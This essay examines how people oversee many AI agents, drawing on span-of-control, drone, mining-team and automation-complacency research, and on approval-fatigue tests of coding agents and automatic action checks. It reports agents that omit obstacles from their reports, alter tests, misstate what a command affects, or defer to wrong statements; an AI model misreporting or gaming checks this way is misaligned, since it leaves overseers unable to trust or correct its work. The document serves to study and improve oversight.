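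American Airlines had cut supervisors to become leaner, and each one was responsible for an average of 33.8 frontline airport workers, compared with 8.7 at Southwest Airlines. American's supervisors had little time to coach workers or watch them work. They passed on performance targets and, when a flight left late, tried to determine which group was to blame. One told Gittell, "We only have time to focus on the bad apples." Southwest's supervisors loaded baggage and filled in for absent staff, and after a delay they asked the workers what had happened and how to prevent it next time.

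Gittell's 2001 paper, *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance*, uses surveys and company records from several sites. It attributes the better results to coordination among the workers, which supervisors with small spans encouraged by working alongside them and giving them feedback. That explanation fits the interviews. But the two airlines differed in much more than their number of supervisors, and a supervisor who loads baggage also adds labor, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from supervision itself.

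Some of this probably doesn't apply to AI agents. Gittell's explanation rests on shared goals and mutual respect among workers. Lattimer and colleagues recommend management research as a source of ideas for organising agents, but they don't expect all of it to transfer. Agents lack human incentives, and a person can return an agent to an earlier state and run it again.

The more relevant finding is that supervisors with 34 workers came to rely on measurements, while those with nine saw the work themselves and found out why it went wrong. Someone supervising dozens of agents faces similar pressure to watch a dashboard instead of the work. Gittell also notes that small spans matter most when jobs depend on one another, partly because workers then find it harder to tell from the work itself how well they are doing. This agrees with the exception Graicunas made for independent jobs, and explains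 it better than his count does.

### Four drones and an operator who doesn't notice

Experiments with drones are closer to supervising several AI agents, because the drones act by themselves and the operator steps in when needed. Cummings and Mitchell review earlier simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft, depending largely on how much the aircraft could do without help. That range is too wide to give a rule for other machines. Their own experiment is more useful, because they recorded why machines had to wait.

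Twelve people, most of them officers or trainee officers, supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy targets at set times. The drones flew planned routes, but the operator had to redirect them when threats appeared or plans changed. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven such events and one with 13.

The researchers measured three kinds of delay. Drones waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator worked out and entered a solution to their problem. They waited 35 seconds in a queue while the operator dealt with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed they needed help. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

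Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only when a drone needed help and the operator wasn't doing anything else. The operators had time to act but didn't know that they should, so more review hours would not have solved the problem. Long and colleagues found the same difficulty among developers running agents in parallel.

Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that overseeing ordinary software mostly means giving commands, while overseeing AI agents means deciding where to direct attention.

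Cummings and Mitchell gave drone operators different amounts of software assistance. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators with this version became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones, and struggled more than the others. A tool that shows someone how to rearrange their agents' work could distract them in the same way.

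Including all the delays reduced the predicted number of drones one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. The reduction was 36% in the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself after giving the operator 30 seconds to veto each action. The computer announced those actions, but the operator still had to notice when a route needed changing.

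These percentages are rough. Only three people used each version, and none of them had flown drones in real operations. Every operator had four drones, so the researchers calculated the capacity from their formula instead of adding drones until people failed. The evidence that operators overlooked machines when they had time to help is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of machines one person can supervise.

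Operators who share a group of machines may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found signs of this in a computer simulation, which they combined with an experiment on teams of operators. The result agrees with the studies in which performance fell once people were busy more than 70% of the time. For a team of three, some slack would also mean that someone is free when an agent causes an unexpected problem.

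### Supervision by exception

Large spans usually depend on supervision by exception, in which a person leaves routine work alone and handles only the cases that need a decision. Garicano's model works this way, and so does Kun Chen, the developer with 20 to 30 agents, who steps in when one gets stuck. This approach is appealing because the supervisor's workload grows with the number of problems instead of the amount of output.

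The main weakness of letting agents decide what to pass on is that the person sees only the problems an agent recognises and reports. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model assumes that workers recognise the problems they can't solve, and that a worker produces nothing if nobody solves the problem. It doesn't include a worker who gets the answer wrong and hands it in as finished, which is roughly what happened in the fruit-fly case.

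Under this assumption, the span formula assigns more agents to each person when the agents get worse at reporting problems. Suppose the invented team's agents can't properly handle 20% of their changes but ask for help with only half of those. The share of changes that raise a question falls to 10%, and the number of agents one person can supervise under the formula rises from 40 to 80. Those 80 agents finish 800 changes a week, including 80 with problems they haven't reported.

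An agent may fail to recognise a problem. Olsen and Goodrich saw this with robots that had to find their way to a target. A robot heading quickly into a dead end was making good progress by its own measure. Operators often spotted the dead end and intervened before the robot detected anything wrong, but only because they were watching. Under supervision by exception, they would have waited for the robot to request help.

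Agents may also fail to report problems. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. An agent can therefore behave better overall and still be harder to supervise by exception. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, but a team that uses such instructions still needs a way to find out what its agents have left out.

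A good report helps only if someone responds to it correctly. The operators who could veto a weapon had 30 seconds to judge whether the action was appropriate. Someone supervising 40 agents can face the same problem with an approval request if they have to reconstruct what the agent was doing before they can decide.

Exception reports are still useful. Suppose the invented team's agents flag 60 of their 300 changes as uncertain, and those 60 contain four of the week's six serious defects. Reading them takes 15 of the team's 24 review hours. In the remaining nine hours, the team can read 36 of the 240 unflagged changes, chosen at random. If a full reading always finds any defect present, the team will catch an average of 4.3 of the six. Without the flags, reading 96 changes at random would catch an average of about 1.9.

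The improvement depends entirely on how good the flags are. If flagged changes are no more likely than others to contain defects, the team is back to catching 1.9 defects, even if it reviews everything the agents flag. The team can only learn whether the flags are useful from the random sample, and this would be slow because the sample turns up about one defect every three weeks.

Teams can also use signals that don't depend on an agent's judgment. A program can alert someone when a required file is missing, or when an agent has made no progress for half an hour or has altered a test. These rules would catch some obstacles that agents leave out of their reports, but someone has to think of each rule in advance. They are less useful for a mistake like the one in the fruit-fly analysis, where the agent completed the task by a method nobody had thought to prohibit.

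To find out how many agents people can supervise before they start to miss errors, researchers would need a different experiment from the ones on robots and drones. They would have to give people different numbers of agents, plant known faults in the work, have the agents report only some of them, and count how many people find in time. They would also have to keep the work per agent constant to tell whether people missed faults because they had more agents to follow or because they had more to read.

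## Teams that manage and check themselves

When agents don't report a problem, a colleague may still notice it. Nobody above the invented team of three reads its work, so its members divide the tasks, run the agents and look at each other's results. Researchers use the term "self-managing team" for a group that divides, carries out and checks its own work without a supervisor directing it. Some of the earliest research on such teams took place in coal mines, where new machinery left miners less able to correct each other's mistakes.

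### What the miners lost

British coal mines were replacing hand methods with machinery in the 1940s, but the results disappointed their managers. *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) examined how the change affected the miners. Trist and Bamforth both worked with the Tavistock Institute, a British social research organisation, and Bamforth had been a miner.

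Under the older methods, a pair or small group of miners worked a short stretch of coal and did the whole job, from cutting and loading to propping up the roof. Anyone who set a prop badly kept working under it, alongside people who knew what a good one looked like.

The longwall method introduced a cutting machine and a conveyor along a much longer coal face. Managers split the work among about 40 men on three shifts and gave most of them a single task. If the cutting shift left an uneven face, the men who loaded the coal discovered it hours later, when the cutters had gone home. The shifts blamed each other, and some men stayed away from work. Supervisors couldn't supply the coordination that the small groups had provided for themselves.

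Trist and Bamforth concluded that a mine's equipment and its social organisation form one system, and that a company has to design them together. This became known as the sociotechnical approach. It implies that a company can damage safety and output by changing only the technology, even if the new machines work well. The old ways of catching mistakes are easy to destroy by accident because nobody designed them.

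One field study couldn't show whether the machines or the way managers had divided the work caused the trouble. Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared mining methods at several levels of mechanisation in north-west Durham. On some longwall faces, each man kept to one task. On others, the men learned several tasks, swapped shifts, picked up the work wherever the last shift had left it and shared their pay equally. These "composite" groups produced more and missed fewer shifts, so the machinery did not rule out self-management. But their training and pay also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference helped most.

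The invented team may have lost something similar. When it had twelve people, each of them read five of their colleagues' changes a week to catch defects, and so also learned what the others were working on and how well it was going. If the three remaining people read only their own agents' changes, nobody learns this any more. If each of them again read five of their colleagues' changes a week, it would take 3.75 of the team's 24 weekly review hours. The team would have time for this, but someone would first have to notice that the old habit had gone.

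Anthropic (2025) found hints of a similar loss when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. People now went to Claude first with questions they once took to colleagues. One employee sent it 80–90% of their questions, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often. People who answer a colleague's questions learn what that colleague is working on and where they are stuck, so colleagues who stop asking each other may also know less about each other's work. However, about half of those interviewed said that collaboration in their team hadn't changed. The responses were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part.

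### What to fix and what to leave open

Albert Cherns, a social scientist, turned this line of research into a set of design rules in *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976). One of them, minimal critical specification, is that designers should specify only what is essential. Managers of a mine might require a safe roof, for example, but let the miners decide who sets the props and in what order. The miners can then adapt to conditions the designer didn't foresee.

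This rule works for people because they already know most of what the job requires. Nobody had to tell miners to keep the roof from collapsing, for example. Delegating to an agent seems to follow the same rule, since a person states a goal and leaves the method open, but the agent may lack that knowledge. In the fruit-fly case, a laboratory colleague would have known to average across all the flies, but the agent used only one fly.

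An Anthropic engineer described a "cold start problem" in which Claude would not know by default much of what the engineer knew about how the team's code worked. More requirements therefore become critical when an agent does the work, and the team has to discover which ones by thinking ahead or by finding mistakes. Writing everything down also takes effort, so this engineer would do the task personally rather than keep refining the instructions.

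How much a team can let its agents decide also depends on what will catch a bad choice. People on the Fermat project could let the agents choose their own methods because Lean would reject any invalid step. The biology laboratory had no such checker, so it needed to either specify the method or review the steps.

### Who is near the error

Under Cherns's rule on variance control, a group that can't prevent a deviation from what the work requires, such as an uneven coal face or a wrong formula, should correct it as close as possible to where it arises. Cherns therefore preferred workers to inspect their own output, which also lets them learn from their mistakes. In the longwall method, by contrast, one shift made the error and another had to deal with it.

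The agent doing the work has the first chance to catch an error. It can run a test and fix a failure within seconds, but it may miss mistakes caused by misunderstanding the task. A program that tests the work after every edit can catch errors almost as soon. The first person who could catch one is usually whoever gave the instruction, and by then that person may be planning another task or taking a break.

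The exception is a mistake in the instruction, such as a researcher asking for the wrong average. The researcher can correct this before the agent starts, which is a good reason to have a colleague read important instructions as well as finished work.

Delay in finding a defect matters more when agents work quickly, because more changes may depend on the faulty one by the time it is found. The invented team used to produce 12 changes per working day and now produces 60. If a defect goes unnoticed for two working days, the team will have made about 120 further changes, compared with 24 before. To keep the number at 24, it would have to find the defect in a fifth of the time.

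The person closest to the agent may also lack the knowledge to recognise its errors. MIT Sloan's *What effective AI leaders already know*, which draws on work by professors Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan, notes that validating an agent's output takes much longer than building the agent. It advises companies to have subject experts do this validation and to reward them for it. For example, an engineer who runs an agent for the finance department might see every step and still miss an accounting mistake. An accountant would be more useful if the agent paused for review after its plan and its first worked example than if the accountant saw only the finished system.

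### Why a small team might oversee well

A small team has advantages in checking its own work. Three people form only three pairs, while twelve form 66, so each person in a team of three can keep up with what the others' agents are doing. If one of them owns the payment system, everyone knows who should look at a suspicious change to it. The owner also has a good reason to look carefully, because they will have to deal with any fault that gets through.

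Small teams also need fewer handovers. When one person plans a task, another supervises the agent and a third reviews the result, each has to explain the work to the next, and some of the reasons behind it get lost. Someone who does all three keeps that knowledge and can stop an agent without asking a manager. People also tend to make less effort when nobody can tell what they contributed, so loafing is less likely in a group of three, where a lack of effort is hard to hide.

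The composite mining groups support part of this case because they did well with broad skills and shared responsibility. But those miners could judge each other's work because they had done each other's jobs. Agents let people produce work in a field without learning it as thoroughly. At Anthropic, an engineer who normally worked on back-end code built a complex user interface with Claude. The engineer told the surprised designers that Claude had done it and "I just prompted it".

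A team can therefore look more versatile than it is. If all three members ship database changes but only one understands databases, the other two add little protection against a database error.

### When trust replaces checking

In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004), Claus Langfred studied 71 self-managing teams of MBA students. Teams whose members trusted each other more also monitored each other less. Their performance suffered when members also had a lot of freedom to decide how to do their own part. This is probably because members who trust each other have less reason to look for each other's mistakes, and working separately gives them fewer chances to notice those mistakes by accident.

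The students weren't supervising agents, and Langfred didn't assign teams to high or low trust at random. But the risky combination closely matches a team of three friends who each run ten agents alone. Members of such a team also take more on trust than they used to. Each is responsible for 100 changes a week and has time to read 32 of them, so a colleague who trusts that person's judgement is also relying on 68 changes the person hasn't read.

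Less trust would not necessarily help. Langfred (2007), in *The downside of self-management*, followed self-managing teams over time and proposed that they may unintentionally restructure themselves inefficiently in response to conflict. Conflict was associated with lower trust, and the teams then gave members less autonomy and made their tasks less interdependent. Agents could make it easier to reduce interdependence, because someone avoiding a colleague can ask an agent for help instead. The two colleagues would then see even less of each other's work.

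Some self-managing teams monitor their members closely. James Barker's *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) describes a small manufacturer of circuit boards that replaced supervisors with teams. The workers agreed on values such as delivering on time, then turned them into strict rules, including some about attendance, and enforced those rules on each other. One worker said he used to be able to relax when the boss left, but now the whole team was watching. Barker concluded that the teams' control was stronger than the supervisors' had been, and harder to see.

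Barker studied only one company, but the case shows that team members can watch each other closely without looking for errors. Lateness is easier to see than a subtle defect, and a team under pressure to deliver might enforce speed, so that anyone who delays a release to read it carefully looks slow. Scheduling checks would help with this and with the problem Langfred found. If everyone reads five randomly chosen changes from colleagues each week, nobody has to justify the time or explain why they don't trust someone.

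### Teams reorganised around AI

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), a well-known experiment on AI and teamwork, suggests that AI can replace part of what a colleague contributes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on product development problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced proposals as good as those from pairs without it. Without AI, research staff leaned toward technical ideas and commercial staff toward commercial ones, but with it both groups produced proposals that balanced the two.

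Random assignment makes this strong evidence about the quality of proposals, but it is much weaker evidence about oversight. The participants used a chat assistant, not agents that ran for hours, and the researchers didn't plant errors to see who would find them. A second person can improve a proposal by adding ideas or by objecting to something false. An AI assistant might add ideas as well as a colleague does but be worse at objecting, and a score for the final proposal doesn't separate the two.

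Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is less rigorous but covers changes in real workplaces. The company interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that some companies had given one person an entire workflow to run, while others had moved staff to tasks that models could not do, including code review.

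In Cherns's terms, each of these two changes is strong where the other is weak. Someone who runs a whole workflow is close to where any error arises and has no handovers to manage, but may have no colleague who knows the work well enough to question it. Moving people into code review adds reviewers, but they may see the work only when it is finished. A company could combine the two by having the owners of neighbouring workflows review each other's work.

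Faisal describes a third arrangement from the interviews, in which staff in sales, operations and finance used coding agents to build tools that would once have required a developer. Of roughly 100 examples of AI-built software, about 80% automated tasks that people had done by hand. A salesperson who builds a tool for their own job can easily spot a strange answer, perhaps sooner than a developer would, but is less likely to notice that the tool exposes customers' data. At one firm, enthusiastic users sent the IT department so many AI-written instructions, one of them seven pages long, that the work of checking fell to IT staff who hadn't asked for it.

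Anthropic chose these companies for variety, and all were its customers, so the interviews can't show how common each arrangement is. The interviews also contain little about mistakes. Research on teams and AI has more often measured the amount or quality of output than the share of errors people catch.

Changes in hiring may add to the problem Langfred identified. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. Judgement helps with oversight, but a team of autonomous people who trust each other needs a deliberate habit of checking, and some members still need enough expertise to recognise technical errors.

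### Are agents members of the team?

These findings about self-correction all come from groups of people, but some of what researchers know about human groups seems to apply to agents. Lattimer and colleagues used ideas from management research to organise agents working on 23 difficult mathematics problems. Agents working independently solved 35% of the problems, a team of four solved 57%, and a more elaborate organisation that explored different approaches in phases solved 78%. However, groups of people also correct themselves for reasons that agents may not share.

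Agents don't share the consequences of a mistake. A miner who set a bad prop could be crushed, and a programmer who ships a bad change may have to repair it at night. A team can reduce an agent's permissions after a failure, which limits the damage it can do next time but doesn't give it a reason to be careful.

Teams of agents can remember past failures to some extent. A team can record a lesson in the standing instructions that every agent receives, which spreads it faster than people spread lessons by talking. But Lattimer and colleagues cite research in which agents often failed to carry what they had learned from one task to the next, even with a memory system. People therefore have to decide which lessons to record and check that agents follow them.

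Rerunning an agent can help a team find where an error arose, but only after someone has noticed the error. If the biology laboratory wanted to know why its agent had used a single fly, it could restart the run just before that step with a clearer instruction and compare the results.

Agents are also only partly able to refuse. Developers train models to decline some harmful requests, and an agent can stop to ask a question. But Lattimer and colleagues point to evidence that models tend to agree with what people tell them, even when it is wrong. An experienced miner could refuse to work under a roof that the supervisor called safe, whereas an agent might accept the supervisor's word. In a team of three people and 30 agents, the most dependable objection to one person's bad plan will probably come from one of the other two people, who can object only if they have seen the plan.

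## Why people miss errors in reliable systems

A colleague can see a plan and still miss its errors, although the calculations for the hypothetical team assumed that a full reading finds every defect. People look less closely at a system that has nearly always been right. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risks warrant because it has been reliable.

People miss errors for other reasons too, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Suppose a member of the invented team asks an agent to delete inactive customer accounts. The agent treats anyone who hasn't paid for six months as inactive, so its command would also delete the accounts of customers who pay once a year. It reports that the command affects only inactive accounts and asks for permission to run it, with a link to the list of accounts.

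A person is complacent if they approve the list without opening it because the last 50 clean-ups went well. Automation bias means following an automated system's output over other available evidence, as when the person opens the list, recognises a paying customer, and still assumes the agent is right.

Attention also declines over a long watch, even in someone who distrusts the system. After two hours of watching the agent's log, the person might miss the line that gives the six-month rule as it scrolls past. Psychologists usually study this decline with signals that appear only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts those experiments with medical screening, where the image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Watching a log is closer to those experiments, while reading a finished change is closer to screening.

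Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. In the example, the request to delete the accounts might be the sixtieth that day, and the person clicks "approve" without reading it.

Another person might reasonably skip the list because a backup can restore any account within minutes and mistakes like this have been rare. That is rational reliance, but an observer couldn't tell it from complacency, because the two differ only in whether the risk justified a check. If 2% of changes contain a serious defect and a check takes 15 minutes, the team spends 12.5 hours reading for each defect it finds, even if readers never miss one. That is a good use of time if the defect would take a week to repair, but not if it would take an hour. At a defect rate of 0.2%, each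 find takes 125 hours. Sensible people would therefore check less as agents improve, unless the remaining errors were very damaging.

The same person can rely on agents deliberately at some times and carelessly at others. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. These users checked less when little was at stake or time was short, and some did so knowingly. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others recognised a lapse only afterwards, including one who became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

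### A second task to attend to

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed that complacency measurably worsens performance. In the study, 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

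After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Later accounts usually put detection at about 33% for the constant group and 82% for the varying group. High reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor. People may stop looking for failures simply because a system has behaved the same way for a long time.

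Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to monitor the system. These participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explains the contrast in terms of attention. When several tasks compete, people shift their attention from the automated task to the ones they have to do by hand. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also persisted despite training and instructions.

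The people in the simulator monitored well only when monitoring had their full attention. People who supervise agents often divide their attention by planning another task or following other agents. Full attention might help them less than it helped in the simulator, though, because someone can look at a faulty change for an hour without understanding it.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Errors also become harder to catch when there are fewer of them. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in artificial baggage scans. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and other researchers have found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

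How well people spot a target seems to depend on how often that kind of target appears, as well as on how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a game about finding illegal items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who finds a clumsy variable name in every second change could feel alert and productive but still be poor at spotting a security hole that turns up twice a year.

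Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people speed up when targets are rare and often answer "nothing there" too hastily. Many of the misses disappeared when people could correct an answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials. The T appeared in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses.

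These miss rates can't be applied directly to reviewing agents' work. A person looking for a T knows exactly what it looks like and decides within seconds, whereas a software defect has no standard appearance and may take 15 minutes to find. The tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is more likely to carry over, because someone who reads a hundred correct changes in a row is at least as likely to rush or daydream as someone who looks at a hundred screens of Ls.

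### Do better agents make worse overseers?

These experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If so, as agents improve and make fewer errors, the people overseeing them will catch a smaller share of those errors.

Even if every step of this argument is right, fewer errors may get through when errors are rare. At the miss rates in the baggage experiment, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets (7%) if half the images contained one, and three of ten (30%) if only 1% did. The miss rate would be more than four times as high, but the number of missed targets would fall by more than 90%.

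The number of undetected errors is the output multiplied by the error rate and by the share that people miss. It rises only if growth in output and in the share missed outweighs the fall in the error rate. The following figures are invented, and assume that the team of three somehow finds time to read everything:

| Changes per week | Defect rate | Defects | Share caught | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
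| 300 | 2% | 6 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 | 70% | 0.9 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 600 | 1% | 6 | 70% | 1.8 |

When the defect rate halves, fewer defects get through as long as the team still catches more than 60% of them. If the team also doubles its output, it has to catch at least as large a share as before to avoid missing more defects. Because agents have made it easy to produce more, the case in the last row is the most worrying.

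The number of defects limits how much damage inattention can do. Consider a team that misses 30% of defects. If its output stays the same and the defect rate falls to less than 30% of its old level, fewer defects will get through than before, even if everyone stops checking.

An undetected error can become more harmful as an agent becomes more reliable, because people give the agent more important work and wider permissions. A single missed error may then do more damage than several did before. The remaining errors may also be harder to see, because developers of models and tests tend to remove the obvious ones first. If so, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors even if they were as attentive as ever, and measures to improve their attention would not restore the earlier rate.

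### How people supervise agents now

Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. The rise in automatic approval could be complacency, where people stop checking after a long run of good results. Anthropic describes the shift as gradual and thinks it reflects steadily growing trust, but complacency would also develop gradually. The rise in interruptions favours Anthropic's interpretation that people now watch for signs of trouble.

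Neither trend is easy to interpret. Some users may have turned off approval requests because they never liked them. A beginner who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, but someone who has turned the requests off has to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. The fall in interventions among Anthropic's own staff, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, is just as ambiguous.

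A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are missing errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in the year, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The company suspects that many people approve requests by reflex. This is plausible, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if the other 3% were harmful. Users also have more reason to ask for changes to a plan than to a request to run a test.

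Anthropic tested whether people read permission requests by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

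This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among people who supervise agents, but it has some weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. Still, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to indicate effective oversight.

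Dissanayake and colleagues studied how people judge finished code by having 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily found the faulty code when a check failed. They often missed defects that passed the checks, and many who missed them were highly confident.

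Some participants ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. Others saw evidence of it but misread it, so paying more attention would not have been enough. This complicates the hopeful reading of the autonomy study, because people who watch for signs of trouble can do well when there are signs but no better than anyone else when an agent's mistake looks like success.

People also believe an agent's account over what they could see themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. In another task, which was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants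 who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a 12-person test, participants found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The test was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test a new display's effects before relying on it.

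### Can oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of agents more than the people who use them. They argue that the user has to pursue a goal, authorise actions, judge results and foresee harm all at once, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can absorb it. Repeated requests tire people out, and long periods without a problem leave them unprepared to step in. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", by which they mean a longer-term loss of skill as well as a loss of attention.

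Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers may end up rewarding confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user less careful. Each step is plausible, but they do not measure the effect.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The objection is stronger than this reply allows, because experienced users of Claude Code have adapted, though we can't tell from the usage data whether they did so by catching more errors or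 by tolerating more risk.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with those who expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. They accept that both are necessary, but argue that people need attention to use an explanation, that a fluent one can increase unwarranted trust in the agent, and that people still need rest however good the display is. The browser experiment supports their claim about trust.

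Mitchell and colleagues answer a more radical objection, that human oversight will become unnecessary once agents reliably do what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that users' approval is a poor guide for training them because people prefer fluent and agreeable output. The objection still seems partly right, since careless oversight will let few errors through if agents become reliable enough. But a team can learn that its agents are that reliable only by checking some of their work.

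### Sending people fewer requests

The most obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* models a reviewer who grows more tired with each request. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions improves safety up to a point and then reduces it, so sending a selection is safer than sending everything. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, and it depends on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire.

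A good filter also makes dangerous requests less rare among those a person reviews. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the filter sends 50 to a person, including nine of the dangerous ones. Dangerous requests then make up 18% of what that person reviews, up from 1% without the filter, but the tenth dangerous request goes ahead without review.

Even with the filter, a person may miss most of the dangerous commands. If people refused 5% of them when worn out and 17% when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop an average of 0.5 of the ten without the filter and about 1.5 with it.

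Anthropic replaced most approval requests with an automatic check that can block an action itself. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers. The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment doesn't show how well they would do that, because it tested people on a stream of mostly routine requests rather than a few important ones.

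### Planting errors

Some employers hide known errors in the work to keep people alert. Airport security systems in many countries insert images of guns or explosives into scans of real bags and notify screeners as soon as they spot one. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in agents' output in the same way, and giving reviewers who miss too many of them a break or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse reviewers' scores.

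Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for letters that appeared in a small share of the displays. In one experiment with 32 people, adding planted targets with feedback raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. Earlier researchers had inserted bursts of frequent targets, which also improved detection but produced more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

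The benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. In another of Becker's experiments, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, people became better at finding Ts but not Os. A team whose planted errors are all missing security checks may therefore be no more likely to notice a wrong tax rate. The team also can't plant the kinds of error nobody has thought of, which are the ones it most needs help noticing.

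Planted errors also take time to read. The invented team can read 96 changes a week, which contain an average of 1.92 serious defects. It would catch 1.31 of them at the students' detection rate without planted targets. If it plants ten faulty changes, it has time for only 86 real ones, which contain an average of 1.72 defects. It would catch 1.30 of those at the students' higher detection rate with planted targets. The improved detection would almost exactly offset the lost reading time.

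Planted errors are more useful as a measurement. The team can't tell how many real defects it misses, but it knows how many errors it planted. After a month it would have about 40 results, enough to estimate the share it catches to within roughly 15 percentage points. That estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. The team also has to remove every planted error before release.

### Making people pause

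Software can also make people wait before they approve something, but the evidence that a delay alone helps is poor. Becker and colleagues list delays among the remedies that failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Another was filming people as they searched, which improved detection generally but didn't reduce the effect. Showing people which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at didn't make them search more thoroughly. If mind wandering causes most of the misses, as Dewis and colleagues argue, a forced wait may give people's minds more time to wander.

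A pause after the decision may help more. In Fleck and Mitroff's study, people often corrected hasty answers when they had the chance. A team could hold a deletion for ten minutes after someone approves it, so that anyone who clicked too fast can cancel it. This would help only people who realise their mistake.

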